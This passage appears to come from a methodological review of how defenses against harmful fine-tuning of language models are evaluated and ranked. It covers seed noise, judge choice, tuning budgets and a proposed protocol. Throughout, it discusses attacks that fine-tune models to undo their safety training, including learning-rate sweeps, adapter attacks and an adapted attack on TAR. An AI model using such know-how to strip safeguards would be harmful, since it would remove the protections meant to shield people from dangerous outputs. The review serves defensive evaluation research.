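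Five models per defense are too few to draw smaller samples from, so pairwise tests are more practical. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) bound a method's rank by counting how many others are significantly better or worse after Holm's correction. If a table has ten defenses including defense Z, and one is significantly safer than Z and six are significantly less safe, Z's rank lies between 2 and 4. The correction can cover only the tests for one defense, but a claim about the complete ranking requires correcting across the tests for the whole table.

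The result also depends on what counts as one observation. Neuhof and Benjamini compared 15 models on a knowledge test with 57 subjects. They could clearly distinguish the models when they treated every answer as a separate observation, but when they treated each subject as one observation, several intervals overlapped and three models could have ranked fourth. The corresponding mistake for defenses is to rank them after resampling only the prompts and not the defended models.

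### Testing worst-case scores

Worst-case scores rise as runs are added, so both defenses need the same number of runs. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 points, the worst of 20 runs is on average 2.1 points higher than the worst of five.

If the defenses have different numbers of runs, evaluators can use the larger set to estimate the expected worst score for the smaller number. For the five scores in the first example of measuring spread (7, 8, 9, 12 and 14), averaging the higher score over all ten possible pairs gives 11.8 for the worst of two runs. The formula from *Show Your Work* gives 11.4 because it allows the same run to be drawn twice. *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021) compared three estimators in simulations and found that two tend to give estimates that are too low, including the one with the smallest overall error. In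 a safety test, a low estimate makes the defense look better than it is.

Welch's test compares means, so it cannot directly compare two maxima. The bootstrap also fails because no resample can contain a score worse than the worst one observed. If both defenses had the same number of runs, a permutation test on the maxima can test whether their scores follow the same distribution. The worst scores for X and Y are 17 and 13, and 42 of the 252 possible groupings give a gap of at least 4 points between the maxima (p = 0.17). This is weaker evidence than the comparison of means, because the maxima depend on only a few of the ten scores.

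An evaluator with more compute can repeat the whole attack sweep on several independently built models and treat the worst score from each sweep as one observation. They can then use Welch's test to compare the defenses' average worst scores, but the sample size is only the number of sweeps.

### Cost and practical importance

Agarwal and colleagues oppose significance tests altogether. They argue that dividing results into significant and nonsignificant is too crude, and that readers often take a nonsignificant result as proof of no difference. For example, a reader told only that the difference between X and Y is "not significant" could conclude that the defenses are equally safe, but the interval from −0.4 to 8.4 also allows a large advantage for Y. Reporting the interval avoids this and takes no more work. Rankings still involve many yes-or-no decisions about which defense comes first,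 so they need some control over false differences.

How much evidence is enough depends on the decision. Someone who must choose today between two defenses that are equally useful and need the same compute should pick the one with the better estimated safety. A paper that claims one defense is better than another should have stronger evidence, because other researchers may build on the claim.

Computing time is a reasonable objection to repeated runs for large models, but less so for methods of Booster's size. At the training and attack times that Huang and colleagues report, nine runs of each of two defenses would take about 35 hours, and 36 runs of each about 141 hours. A small pilot can also show which kind of repetition is worth adding. In Messing's safety example, using three judges and three versions of the judging prompt cut the estimated standard error by 49 percent at nine times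 the cost, while a full design at 120 times the cost cut it by only another 5 percent. Reveron-Fonseca found that scoring each trained agent three times lowered the number of seeds needed to detect a 5-point gap only from 43 to 36, so most of that budget should go to new training runs.

A statistically significant gap can be too small to matter. With enough runs, a test will detect a difference between 20.0 and 19.5 percent, but few people would choose a defense because of it. Neuhof and Benjamini suggest setting a margin in advance and testing whether the gap exceeds it. Before the experiment, Reveron-Fonseca set a required advantage of 15 points, and the measured advantage was 3.3 points. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.041 after Holm's correction), but Reveron-Fonseca counted the hypothesis as unsupported.

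Requiring the gap between two defenses to exceed a margin increases the number of runs needed. If only gaps above 3 points matter and the true gap is 5, the test has to detect the 2 points beyond the margin, which takes about 36 runs per defense when the standard deviation is 3 points.

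## Whether published differences between defenses are larger than the noise

A paper's tables often contain enough information to estimate how much of a defense's lead could be noise, even if the paper reports no significance test. The number of test prompts gives the prompt error. The studies of safety training suggest that seeds add a standard deviation of about 2 to 5 points for a mid-range score. The estimates below apply these figures to published scores. They don't involve rerunning any experiments, so they cannot reveal faults in the code, such as the fixed data order in the RepNoise evaluation.

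### What six papers report

The six papers in the table below each introduce a defense and compare it with at least two of Vaccine, Lisa and Booster. They are not a random sample of the dozens of defense papers, so they can't show how common a practice is in the field.

*Antibody* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026) first trains the model so that harmful examples produce only small gradients. During fine-tuning, it gives little weight to examples where the model assigns a higher probability to a standard refusal than to the training answer. The PATCHER row refers to *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks*. Lu and colleagues call their defense Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR).

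| Paper | Defense seeds | Attack seeds | Error bars | Test prompts | Lead over the next-best method, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues (Booster) | none given with the scores | none given with the scores | none | 1,000 | 0.35 (average of four tasks) |
| Nguyen and colleagues (Antibody) | 3 seeds, stage not stated | 3 seeds, stage not stated | none | 699 | 8.25 (average of four tasks) |
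| PATCHER paper | not stated | 5 | standard deviation over seeds | 200 to 250 per test set | 4.7 to 37.8 (nine combinations) |
| Lu and colleagues (SBR) | not stated | not stated | none in the main tables | 1,000 | 19.4 (average of four tasks) |
| Entesari and Fazlyab | 3, shared with the attack | 3 | standard deviation over seeds | 700 | closest rival unclear |
| Akram and colleagues (VaccineBooster) | 1 unseeded run | 1 unseeded run | none | 10 | none (Booster alone leads) |

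When a defense acts during fine-tuning, as Lisa, SBR, and the method of Entesari and Fazlyab do, each attack run is also a new run of the defense, so one seed can cover both. Booster and PATCHER are applied before the attack starts, so their defense seed is separate. The PATCHER paper does not report whether the defended model was rebuilt for each attack seed.

Lu and colleagues remark that three to five seeds are usually enough for statistical significance, but they are discussing a side experiment with eight random trials, and they don't report how many seeds they used for their main results. They did repeat one experiment on SBR three times, each time drawing a different set of the harmful questions that the defense uses as reference points.

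### How large a lead has to be

Suppose scores have a standard deviation of s points between seeds, and a paper averages r runs of each method. Two equally good methods will then differ by less than

1.96 · s · √(2/r)

points in 95 percent of comparisons. With one run each, a lead has to exceed 8.3 points if s is 3, and 13.9 points if s is 5. With three runs the thresholds fall to 4.8 and 8.0 points, and with five runs to 3.7 and 6.2.

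The next table applies this to individual leads. It treats each task in a multi-task average as a separate run. The prompt errors are somewhat too large because they assume that each method answered different prompts, while the methods in a paper normally answer the same ones. The table treats each score from Lu and colleagues and the Booster paper as coming from one run.

| Lead | Points | Prompt standard error | Needed if s = 3 | Needed if s = 5 | Verdict |
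|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Booster over Lisa, four tasks | 0.35 | 0.8 | 4.2 | 6.9 | within the noise |
| Antibody over Lisa, four tasks | 8.25 | 0.8 | 2.9 | 4.9 | too large for noise |
| Antibody over Booster, movie reviews | 12.8 | 1.4 | 4.8 | 8.0 | too large for noise |
| Antibody over Lisa, school mathematics | 4.6 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 8.0 | unclear |
| Antibody over Booster and Lisa combined, three tasks | 0.5 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 4.6 | within the noise |
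| PATCHER over no defense, BeaverTails attack, HEx-PHI prompts | 32.1 | 4.7 | 3.7 | 6.2 | too large for noise |
| PATCHER over no defense, Toxic-DPO attack, AdvBench prompts | 4.7 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 6.2 | within the noise |
| SBR over DeepAlign, school mathematics | 15.1 | 1.5 | 8.3 | 13.9 | too large for noise |

The DeepAlign defense keeps the probabilities of a reply's first few tokens close to the safe model's. SBR's smallest lead over DeepAlign on the four main tasks is 15.1 points.

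These verdicts assume that seed noise is roughly normally distributed, so they do not rule out a defense that usually holds but sometimes collapses, as RepNoise did. The thresholds for Antibody and PATCHER also assume that the defense was rebuilt for each run. If all runs shared one build, and most of the variation came from the defense seed, the thresholds for one run would apply. Antibody's 12.8-point difference would then exceed the threshold at s = 3 but not at s = 5, while PATCHER's 32.1-point difference would exceed it at both.

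### Leads that depend on the comparison

Antibody's lead averages 8.25 points across three wins and one large loss. It scores 1.2 to 1.5 on movie reviews, news topics and school mathematics, or about nine harmful answers out of 699. On general instructions (AlpacaEval), it scores 24.2, compared with 11.4 for Lisa. Nguyen and colleagues ran this task with only one seed to save money. The 12.7-point gap is about six times the standard error from sampling prompts, but a seed spread of 5 points could produce it.

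We can't tell whether the lead on school mathematics is larger than the noise, because the spread of the scores is unknown. Scores near zero have little room to vary, so Antibody's 1.24 probably varies less than a 3-point standard deviation implies, and Lisa's 5.86 may too. Nguyen and colleagues already have the three scores behind each average, and publishing them would do much to settle the question.

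The missing spread matters even more for Antibody on Gemma-2-9B, where it scores 11.30 on movie reviews, compared with 1.91 and 0.91 on the other two tasks. Runs of 11, 11 and 12 would give almost exactly this average, and would mean that Antibody is moderately weak on this combination of model and task. But runs of 1, 1 and 32 would give the same average, and would mean that it broke down in one run out of three.

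Antibody acts both before and during fine-tuning, so a natural comparison is Booster followed by Lisa, which also covers both stages. Antibody's lead over this combination on Llama-2-7B shrinks to 1.04, 0.47 and 0.05 points on the three tasks. Tuning could account for a lead of that size. Nguyen and colleagues tried several weights for one part of Antibody on school mathematics and kept the one that scored 1.24. The other nonzero weights scored 1.72 to 2.15, all worse than the combination's 1.29.

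PATCHER has the best-documented leads of the six papers. Eight of its nine leads are statistically significant in Welch's tests using the published standard deviations, even after Holm's correction. The exception is the 4.7-point lead in the table (p ≈ 0.17).

Its leads turn out to depend much more on the judge than on the seeds. The main results use the language model Qwen3-Max as the judge. Averaged over three sets of prompts after the BeaverTails attack, the undefended model scores 51.1 and PATCHER 20.9, a lead of 30.2 points. The PATCHER paper also gives results from four other judges:

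| Judge | No defense | Booster | PATCHER | PATCHER's lead over no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 51.1 | 54.9 | 20.9 | 30.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 21.6 | 38.2 | 16.9 | 4.7 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 21.4 | 35.1 | 15.7 | 5.7 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 13.5 | 24.5 | 10.2 | 3.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.5 | 27.6 | 11.5 | 4.0 |

PATCHER comes first with every judge, but its lead shrinks to 3 to 6 points with four of the five. If the standard deviations for these judges also come from five seeds, Welch's test gives p-values from 0.02 to 0.09. The choice of judge also affects Booster, which trails the undefended model by 4 points with Qwen3-Max and by 11 to 17 points with the others.

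The paper compares Qwen3-Max's judgments with one student's labels on 650 answers. The judge flagged 139 answers and the student 137, so the judge was about right on average. But the judge's 21 percent flag rate matches PATCHER's score, and every other method in the comparison scored above 50 percent. The sample therefore probably contained mostly PATCHER's answers. If so, the check provides little evidence on whether the judge is too harsh on the undefended model.

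### Leads that the published figures cannot settle

Entesari and Fazlyab's defense is fairly clearly better than no defense. With three seeds, its 22.6-point lead on Qwen-3.5-4B with movie reviews is well beyond both thresholds. It is harder to say which other defense comes closest, because AsFT kept harmfulness low on school mathematics only with a large loss of accuracy. Ranking AsFT against their defense would require a rule for how much accuracy a defense may lose.

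VAA's low scores on Zephyr-7B in the tests by Zloczower and colleagues are also hard to judge, because they come from only one defense seed. The success could be due to that checkpoint rather than the method. Prompt error can't explain the scores, since each has a standard error below 0.01.

*Gradient Immunity* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a defense that does not fit into the same ranking. The defense adds a fixed module after the model's last layer, which multiplies the model's internal state by a matrix computed to make the result close to zero for the defender's harmful examples. This also makes the gradient vanish, so the model learns almost nothing from similar examples. In six combinations of model and dataset, harmful compliance after fine-tuning stayed close to its level before release.

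This evaluation excludes attackers who remove, bypass or retrain the module, and assumes a small budget of around 100 harmful examples. PATCHER and TAR let the attacker change every weight, so a lower score for the module would not show that it is the stronger defense, even if the score were averaged over many seeds. The matrix is calculated rather than trained, so testing its stability would require changing the harmful examples used to compute it.

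### The same baseline in different papers

If noise and small differences in setup had little effect, a baseline would get about the same score in every paper that tests it under closely matched conditions. Such matches are rare because papers use different models, tasks or shares of harmful data, but the setup in the Booster paper's appendix closely matches that of Nguyen and colleagues. In both, Llama-2-7B was fine-tuned for 20 epochs on 900 school mathematics examples and 100 harmful ones, and the judge was the same kind of moderation model.

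| Method | Booster's paper | Nguyen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Booster | 9.5 | 2.9 |
| Lisa | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| Vaccine | 10.5 | 13.1 |

The defenses rank in the same order in both papers, but the gap between first and last is 1 point in one paper and 10 points in the other. Booster's two scores differ by 6.6 points, about six times the prompt standard error. Variation between seeds could nearly explain this difference. If s, the standard deviation across seeds, is 3 points, the difference between one run and an average of three has a standard error of 3.5 points, so 6.6 points is about 1.9 standard errors.

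Several differences in setup remain:

- The Booster paper used 1,000 BeaverTails instructions as test prompts, while Nguyen and colleagues used 699 questions from a separate BeaverTails test set.
- Nguyen and colleagues built new datasets because the earlier ones shared examples between the defense training, the attack and the test.
- They trained the defenses on 4,972 pairs of harmful requests and refusals, and the Booster paper on 5,000.
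- Batch size and other training details may also differ.

The difference of 28 safety examples is too small to matter by itself, but the choice of examples could matter because Booster relies heavily on this data. In a stronger attack, where one in five examples was harmful, Nguyen and colleagues found that Booster scored 9.1 with the full set, 31.2 with 2,500 examples and 43.5 with 1,000.

The two papers agree more closely on how Booster fails. When the attack data grows from 500 to 2,500 examples, Booster's score rises from 3.8 to 50.9 in the Booster paper and from 1.6 to 44.5 in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, who use a larger share of harmful data. Large effects like this one seem to carry over between setups even when individual scores do not.

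The PATCHER paper shows how much changing only the learning rate can move a baseline's score. In addition to its main attacks, which train all the weights, it reports attacks that train adapters on Qwen2.5-1.5B. At the lower of two learning rates, the harmfulness score was 0.4 for Booster and 1.3 for the undefended model. At a rate five times as high, the scores were 62.7 and 67.5. A paper that used only the weaker attack could truthfully report that Booster reduced harmful answers by two thirds, but both scores are too low for the comparison to mean much.

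PATCHER has no clear lead in these adapter attacks. It scored 0.7 in the weak attack and 61.0 in the strong one, where it was 1.7 points ahead of Booster. With 700 prompts, the standard error of that gap is about 2.6 points.

### Beating no defense and beating the closest rival

In the Booster paper, Booster's average lead over the undefended model is about 15 points, well above the 6.9 points needed at s = 5, so the paper is good evidence that Booster helped under that attack. Booster's lead over Lisa is negligible, so the paper provides almost no evidence that it was the better of the two defenses.

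In the main PATCHER comparison, PATCHER did best and the undefended model came second, ahead of Vaccine, Booster and TAR. This result shows that PATCHER is better than no defense. It would show that PATCHER is better than Booster at its best only if Booster's settings suited the test.

The next table shows, across papers, the average harmfulness score for each of the three older methods minus the undefended model's score. A negative number means the defense helped. The PATCHER rows average over three sets of prompts, and the others over three or four tasks.

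| Source and model | Vaccine | Lisa | Booster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Booster's paper, Llama-2-7B | −4.8 | −15.0 | −15.4 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | +7.3 | −18.3 | −14.5 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Qwen-2-7B | −0.9 | −13.9 | −23.3 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, Gemma-2-9B | +9.6 | −10.6 | −14.3 |
| Lu and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B | −8.2 | −18.3 | −8.4 |
| PATCHER paper, Qwen2.5-1.5B | +13.1 | not tested | +3.8 |
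| PATCHER paper, Qwen3-4B | +6.0 | not tested | −1.0 |
| PATCHER paper, Llama-3-8B | +4.0 | not tested | +0.1 |

Lisa helped by 11 to 18 points in all five rows where a team tested it. These rows come from three papers, two of them by teams that did not develop Lisa. This is about the strongest published evidence, though it applies only when the provider controls the training.

Booster also helped in these five rows, where the attackers trained only adapters. In the other three, where the attackers changed every weight, it made almost no difference or did slightly worse than no defense. The type of attack explains this pattern better than chance does, but the PATCHER paper also used different models, settings and judges.

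Vaccine's effect ranges from 8 points better than no defense to 13 points worse. Several of these differences, in both directions, are too large to be seed noise, so running more seeds would not make the results agree. Unsuitable hyperparameters are a likely cause.

### Consistent leads without repeated seeds

Even without repeated seeds, wins across several models, tasks and data mixtures can be good evidence that a defense is better, because it would be unlikely to win every time by chance. This reasoning works well when each setting uses new random choices for both the defense and the attack.

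SBR nearly meets this condition. Lu and colleagues compare it with DeepAlign in 15 settings, which cover three models, four tasks and four shares of harmful data. SBR acts during fine-tuning, so each setting is a new run of the defense. SBR beats DeepAlign in all 15, by 10 to 27 points. If the two methods were equally good and the settings independent, the chance of either one winning all 15 would be about 1 in 16,000.

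SBR's lead averages 20.1 points across the settings, with a standard deviation of 4.8, which also gives an estimate of the noise. The standard deviation includes real differences between models and tasks as well as seeds and prompts, so the seed noise in the lead is probably no larger. If both methods vary equally, each would have a standard deviation of at most about 3.4 points.

SBR never scored above 10.3 in the 15 settings, which makes even a rare collapse less likely. If it collapsed in one run out of five, 15 independent runs would all go well only 3.5 percent of the time (0.8¹⁵). A collapse rate of 5 percent would still go undetected 46 percent of the time.

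The argument is weaker when all the settings share one defended model. With the values used earlier for the defense seed (D = 2.4) and the attack seed (A = 1.5), the average lead over six settings has a standard error of

√(2 · (D² + A²/6)) = 3.5 points

if each method was built once, and

√(2 · (D² + A²)/6) = 1.6 points

if each was built anew for every setting. Testing one Booster model against six shares of harmful data, for example, mostly repeats the luck of that one build.

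A consistent lead can also come from an error that affects every setting in the same way. A rival with unsuitable hyperparameters will lose on every task, and a judge that gives low scores to one style of answer will do so for every model that uses it. SBR's 15 wins therefore do not show that DeepAlign had suitable hyperparameters. The tables may also contain mistakes. In Lu and colleagues' results for Qwen2.5-7B, three of Vaccine's four scores and the reported average are identical to those for Llama-3.1-8B. The four printed scores average 61.8, but the table gives 62.8, so someone probably copied part of the row. This does not affect SBR's lead over DeepAlign.

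Counting wins can also hide the size of a loss. Antibody beats the combination of Booster and Lisa in eight of nine pairings of model and task. A two-sided sign test gives p = 0.04 if the nine pairings are independent. But Antibody wins those eight by 0.05 to 1.3 points and loses the ninth, Gemma-2-9B with movie reviews, by 7.2. Averaged over all nine pairings, the combination is safer by 0.2 points.

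The settings also have to cover the conditions where the defense might fail. Li and colleagues found that a defense's effectiveness depends on the model's architecture and how much safety training the model already has, so wins within one model family may not carry over to others. PATCHER kept its first place in ten of eleven tests that changed the harmless data, batch size, learning rate, schedule or optimizer. In four further attacks that changed the training objective, it scored better than the undefended model in two, by 6.6 and 2.2 points, and worse in the other two, by 6.8 and 1.4 points.

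## A protocol for rankings that can be trusted

Many of the doubts about published leads concern choices that evaluators could have settled before the experiment, such as the rivals' hyperparameters, the judge and the number of seeds. A sound comparison would take these steps in order:

1. State who the attacker is, what the attacker can change, and what the comparison is supposed to show. Otherwise a defense can win under an attack that its users will never face.
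2. Fix the main harmfulness score, the utility limit and the smallest difference that matters, so that nobody can later pick the measure that favors one method.
3. Give every defense and the undefended baseline the same declared tuning budget, so that extra tuning cannot pass for a better method.
4. Tune on attacks and prompts that the final test does not use, because a defense can otherwise win by fitting the test.
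5. Run a separate attack sweep on each defended model, since a single shared attack may happen to suit the winner.
6. Rebuild each defense and repeat the selected attack with new seeds, which removes the luck that comes with selecting the best score.
7. Publish every run, the mean, the worst score over a stated number of attacks, and an interval for each rank, so that rare failures and ties remain visible.

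### The claim and the main score

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends describing the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Without that description, a claim of robustness is often impossible to test, or trivially false because an attacker without limits can always succeed. The paper is about altered inputs that fool image classifiers, but the same reasoning applies to fine-tuning.

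Qi and colleagues cite the TL-15 rating for safes, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. A defense could have a similar label, such as "up to 1,024 steps of fine-tuning on public harmful data by someone who knows how the defense works". An attack outside these limits is still worth publishing, but it does not refute the claim. The label also determines which methods to compare, so Lisa, for example, does not belong in a ranking of defenses for open-weight models.

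The main score should depend on the setting. For accidental damage, it should be the average over attack seeds. For open weights, a suitable score is the worst result from five attacks on each defended model, averaged over several independently built models.

Evaluators should fix the utility limit as an absolute floor, as explained earlier, and preferably test more than one ability. Hossain and colleagues found that when an attack cut MMLU-Pro accuracy by at least 10 percent, scores on each of four other ability tests also fell by at least 10 percent in 79 to 89 percent of cases. Evaluators who rely on a single test would therefore sometimes misjudge utility.

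Evaluators also need to fix the grading rule in advance. The released TAR checkpoint left out the required answer letter in 22 percent of its MMLU-Pro responses, and a more lenient grader raised its accuracy from 18 to 24 percent. In the same study, changes in StrongREJECT harmfulness scores correlated only 0.54 to 0.71 with changes on three other safety tests. It makes sense to report a second harmfulness score, but the ranking should use the one the evaluators named in advance.

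### Tuning and attacking on equal terms

Two older checklists cover most of what a paper should report about tuning. ACL's *Reproducibility Checklist*, from a language-processing conference, and the *Machine Learning Paper Reproducibility Checklist* both include the exact number of training runs, the range searched for each hyperparameter and the method for choosing the final values. A paper that compares defenses should report these details for every rival method as well as its own.

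A random split does not separate the tuning data from the final test well enough. *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks* suggests building the defense without one category of harm, such as animal abuse in BeaverTails, and then attacking with that category. The final test should also use different types of attack from those used in tuning. Carlini and colleagues warn that a defense can overfit to the attack used in its training, so testing with the same attack probably overstates the defense's strength.

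The *Immunization* paper recommends that the attack sweep cover learning rates from one too low for the model to learn anything to one high enough to ruin it. If the most damaging learning rate is at the edge of the range, the range is too narrow. The same sweep should break the undefended baseline. If it doesn't, the attack code is probably faulty.

Carlini and colleagues recommend checking that an attack was long enough by confirming that doubling the number of iterations does not make it more successful. Fine-tuning needs a different version of this check because a longer attack can also destroy the model's abilities. Evaluators can save checkpoints during the attack and measure the harmfulness of the most harmful one that still meets the utility limit. If doubling the attack's length raises this harmfulness score by more than the smallest difference that matters, the original attack was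 too short for the ranking.

The same check works for other parts of the attack. Hossain and colleagues ran 70 trials of an adapter attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 64 harmful examples, and the best trials scored around 0.63 on StrongREJECT. Adding two more optimizers to the search did not raise the best scores, but using 3,000 examples raised them to around 0.7. The search over optimizers was apparently wide enough, while the amount of data was still limiting the attack.

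A sweep over standard settings can miss a weakness specific to one defense. Evaluators should also test each defense with at least one attack designed by someone who has studied how it works. Qi and colleagues found their reliable attack on TAR this way.

### Why the final runs have to be new

Suppose a team tries eight settings of a defense that are all equally good, each with a true average harmfulness score of 20 and a standard deviation of 3 points between seeds. The team runs each setting once, gets scores of 17, 22, 19, 15, 24, 20, 21 and 22, and selects the setting that scored 15. When it repeats that setting with five new seeds, it gets 21, 18, 23, 19 and 20, an average of 20.2, so the apparent 5-point improvement was due to chance.

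The final measurement should use only the new runs, because including the original 15 in the average would give 19.3 and bring back part of the error.

Usually some of the improvement is real, as in the earlier example of unequal tuning, and the retest shows how much.

Equal tuning budgets don't remove this problem. Suppose two defenses are equally safe at every setting, but the standard deviation between seeds is 2 points for the first and 5 for the second. After eight trials each, the selected score is too low by an average of 2.8 points for the first and 7.1 for the second. The second defense would therefore appear to win by more than 4 points.

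An attack sweep has the opposite bias, because it selects the highest score. The two errors are unlikely to cancel exactly, since their sizes depend on the number of trials and on how noisy each defense's scores are.

The rule about new runs has one exception. If a model from the sweep meets the utility limit and is still harmful on new prompts, the attack has broken that checkpoint, even if rerunning the attack with the same settings usually fails.

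If a team uses its final runs to make a choice, such as changing a setting because it dislikes the result, those runs become tuning runs and the team needs new ones for the final comparison. Announcing the seeds in advance also helps, because readers can see whether any runs are missing.

### A ranking with ties

Suppose six defenses and the undefended baseline each get ten new builds, with a standard deviation of 3 points between builds. Comparing all 21 pairs with Welch's test and Holm's correction could give this ranking (the scores are invented):

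| Method | Harmfulness score | Possible ranks |
|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 to 3 |
| B | 10 | 1 to 3 |
| C | 11 | 1 to 3 |
| D | 19 | 4 to 5 |
| E | 20 | 4 to 5 |
| F | 27 | 6 |
| Undefended | 33 | 7 |

A, B and C share first place. Rank intervals are better than fixed groups because ties can overlap. If A scored 7 instead of 8, the tests would separate it from C but not from B. A would then rank 1 to 2, B 1 to 3, and C 2 to 3.

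The interval for the gap between two tied defenses shows whether one could still be meaningfully better. Suppose the smallest difference that matters is 4 points. The 95 percent interval for D and E runs from −1.8 to 3.8 points, so the two are equal for practical purposes. For A and B it runs from −0.8 to 4.8, so a meaningful advantage for A is still possible.

### What six defenses would cost

The following plan covers six defenses and the undefended baseline. A build is one run of safety training, with or without a defense.

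| Stage | Work for each method | Builds in total | Attack runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning | 16 settings, one build each, two attacks per build | 112 | 224 |
| Attack sweep | one new build, 40 trials for each of three attack types | 7 | 840 |
| Final measurement | ten new builds, five attacks each at the most damaging settings | 70 | 350 |
| Total | | 189 | 1,414 |

That makes 1,603 training runs, which would take about 490 hours at the speeds Booster's developers report. Tuning accounts for almost half of this time because builds take much longer than attacks.

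If the standard deviation is 3 points, ten builds per method are about enough to detect a 4-point gap between two methods chosen in advance. The detectable gap rises to about 6 points under the strictest threshold in Holm's correction for 21 pairs.

Other defenses and attacks can take much more computation. Qi and colleagues estimate that a 1,000-step attack on TAR takes about a hundred times as much as a 1,000-example attack on RepNoise. At the earlier estimate of nine minutes per attack on TAR, all 1,414 attacks would take 212 hours on four GPUs. Scoring adds to this time because every attacked model has to answer both the harmful prompts and the ability questions.

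Staff time may be a bigger obstacle than computing. Carlini and colleagues mention a 2018 re-evaluation of published defenses in which the researchers spent five times as long reimplementing the defenses as attacking them. Working code from the developers would therefore save more than slightly reducing the number of runs would.

### A cheaper version in two stages

Evaluators can save about half of the computing time by screening all the methods with few runs and confirming only the leaders.

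| Stage | Work for each method | Builds in total | Attack runs in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening, all seven methods | four settings with one attack each, then three new builds of the best setting with five varied attacks each | 49 | 133 |
| Confirmation, best three defenses and the baseline | the full attack sweep and final measurement | 44 | 680 |
| Total | | 93 | 813 |

These 906 runs would take about 250 hours. The two-stage version saves more time as the number of defenses grows. With 20 defenses, it takes less than a third as long as the full protocol.

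The final ranking has to leave out the screening scores because they helped select the leaders. Otherwise the luck that got a defense through the first stage would also raise its final rank.

Screening can also eliminate the best defense. Suppose one defense is truly 4 points safer than five rivals that are equally safe as one another, with a standard deviation of 3 points between builds. The best defense would miss the top three about 12 percent of the time with one build per defense, and about 2 percent of the time with three.

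Poor tuning is a larger danger. If only one setting in ten works well, four random trials find a good one 34 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for 16 trials. The published table should therefore label the eliminated methods "not confirmed" rather than worse than the finalists.

A small laboratory that cannot afford even this version can still make several useful claims:

- It can refute a claim of resistance with one successful attack within the stated limits, as long as the attacked model keeps its abilities.
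- It can describe a single checkpoint. If 20 attacks with different seeds all fail, the success rate of that attack on that checkpoint is probably below 14 percent (a one-sided 95 percent limit).
- It can show that a defense with a large effect beats no defense. Three builds of each are usually enough to detect a gap of about 9 points if the standard deviation is 3.

A comparison with only two builds can't show which of several close defenses is best. If laboratories use the same protocol and publish every run, they can combine their results. Five laboratories with two builds each would have the ten that the final measurement needs, but they would have to check for differences between laboratories before treating the builds as one sample.

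### What existing guidelines leave out

Qi and colleagues' checklist comes closest to this protocol in its treatment of attacks. They recommend repeating attacks with different seeds and reporting the worst result, using well-tested attack code, and either narrowing the claim about the defense or searching the whole range of attacks the claim covers. They also recommend broad tests for side effects. But they wrote the checklist to judge whether a single defense holds up, so it has no rules for tuning rival defenses, rebuilding them with new defense seeds, or testing the differences between them.

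The *Immunization* paper defines what a good defense must achieve, including keeping the model able to learn harmless tasks, which attack results alone do not show. It also proposes a strict threshold for success, under which the attacked model should be no more harmful than the original safety-trained model was before the attack. Its guidelines do not cover seeds, tuning budgets or statistical tests, so a researcher could follow them and still publish a ranking based on one lucky run per method.

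Carlini and colleagues give the most thorough advice on checking whether an attack failed because of a mistake. They call their list "neither necessary nor sufficient" and warn against following it mechanically. Since their attacks mostly target a finished classifier, their list includes little about variation between training runs.

Hossain and colleagues' TamperBench toolkit makes much of the protocol practical. One command can run an attack sweep, test harmfulness and ability, and save the results, and the same software can tune defenses. The remaining gaps are mostly in how researchers use it. The published evaluation built each defense once per base model, mostly with default settings, and took the final scores from the same trials that selected the attacks. Researchers could add new builds and new attack seeds with the same toolkit.

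Conference checklists apply to far more papers but are easier to satisfy. The paper template for NeurIPS (2026), a major machine learning conference, lets authors answer "No" to a checklist question if they justify it, for example by explaining that error bars would take too much computation. Such an answer is generally not a reason for rejection. The NeurIPS (2022) guidelines contained the same exception. The exception is reasonable for a paper with one training run that requires a lot of computation, but much less so for a claim that one small adapter-based defense beats another by two points.

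Recht (2025), in *standard error of what now*, criticizes the growing number of statistical rules at NeurIPS but agrees that it is good to check whether a result is stable. Under a 2024 addition he quotes, authors should state which sources of variation their error bars cover. This is probably the most useful rule for defenses, since an error bar over prompts can be narrow even when a new defense seed would reverse the ranking.

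### Objections

If everyone uses the same test suite, developers will tune their defenses to it, though they may not mean to. Suppose a developer submits 20 equally good versions of a defense, and the evaluator measures each with ten builds. If the standard deviation between builds is 3 points, the top-scoring version will look about 1.8 points safer than it is. Limiting the number of submissions reduces this error.

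Evaluators can also keep some prompts and attack data private during each round, then publish and replace them. Carlini and colleagues accept a secret in a defense only if it is easy to replace and impossible to extract through queries, and the same conditions would suit a private test set. But private prompts don't help if every type of attack is familiar, so the suite also needs new attacks. Carlini and colleagues planned to keep updating their checklist because they expected the common mistakes to change.

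Another valid objection is that no finite sweep can prove worst-case safety, however many seeds it uses. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion times, where a million random tests have less than a 0.1 percent chance of finding a failure. The highest score in a sweep shows only that the true worst case is at least that bad. The adapted attacks and the doubling check matter because a defense can rank first just by having weaknesses that are harder to find.

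The *Immunization* paper recommends looking for mathematical guarantees, such as a minimum number of examples needed to undo a defense. Such a guarantee would be stronger than any sweep but would hold only under its assumptions. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues noted that proofs for image classifiers covered specific sets of images, and that the best unproven defenses often appeared far more robust. Until similar proofs exist for fine-tuning, a ranking can only describe how defenses performed against a stated search.

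The last objection is that developers should not grade their own defenses. Carlini and colleagues stress how easily researchers fool themselves after working hard on a defense, because a failed attack looks like a successful defense. But outside evaluators may train an unfamiliar defense badly. A sensible split would have developers choose the settings within the declared budget and supply the code, while outsiders run the attack sweep and final measurement. For six defenses and the baseline, the outsiders would run 77 builds and 1,190 attacks, which would take about 260 hours at Booster's speeds.

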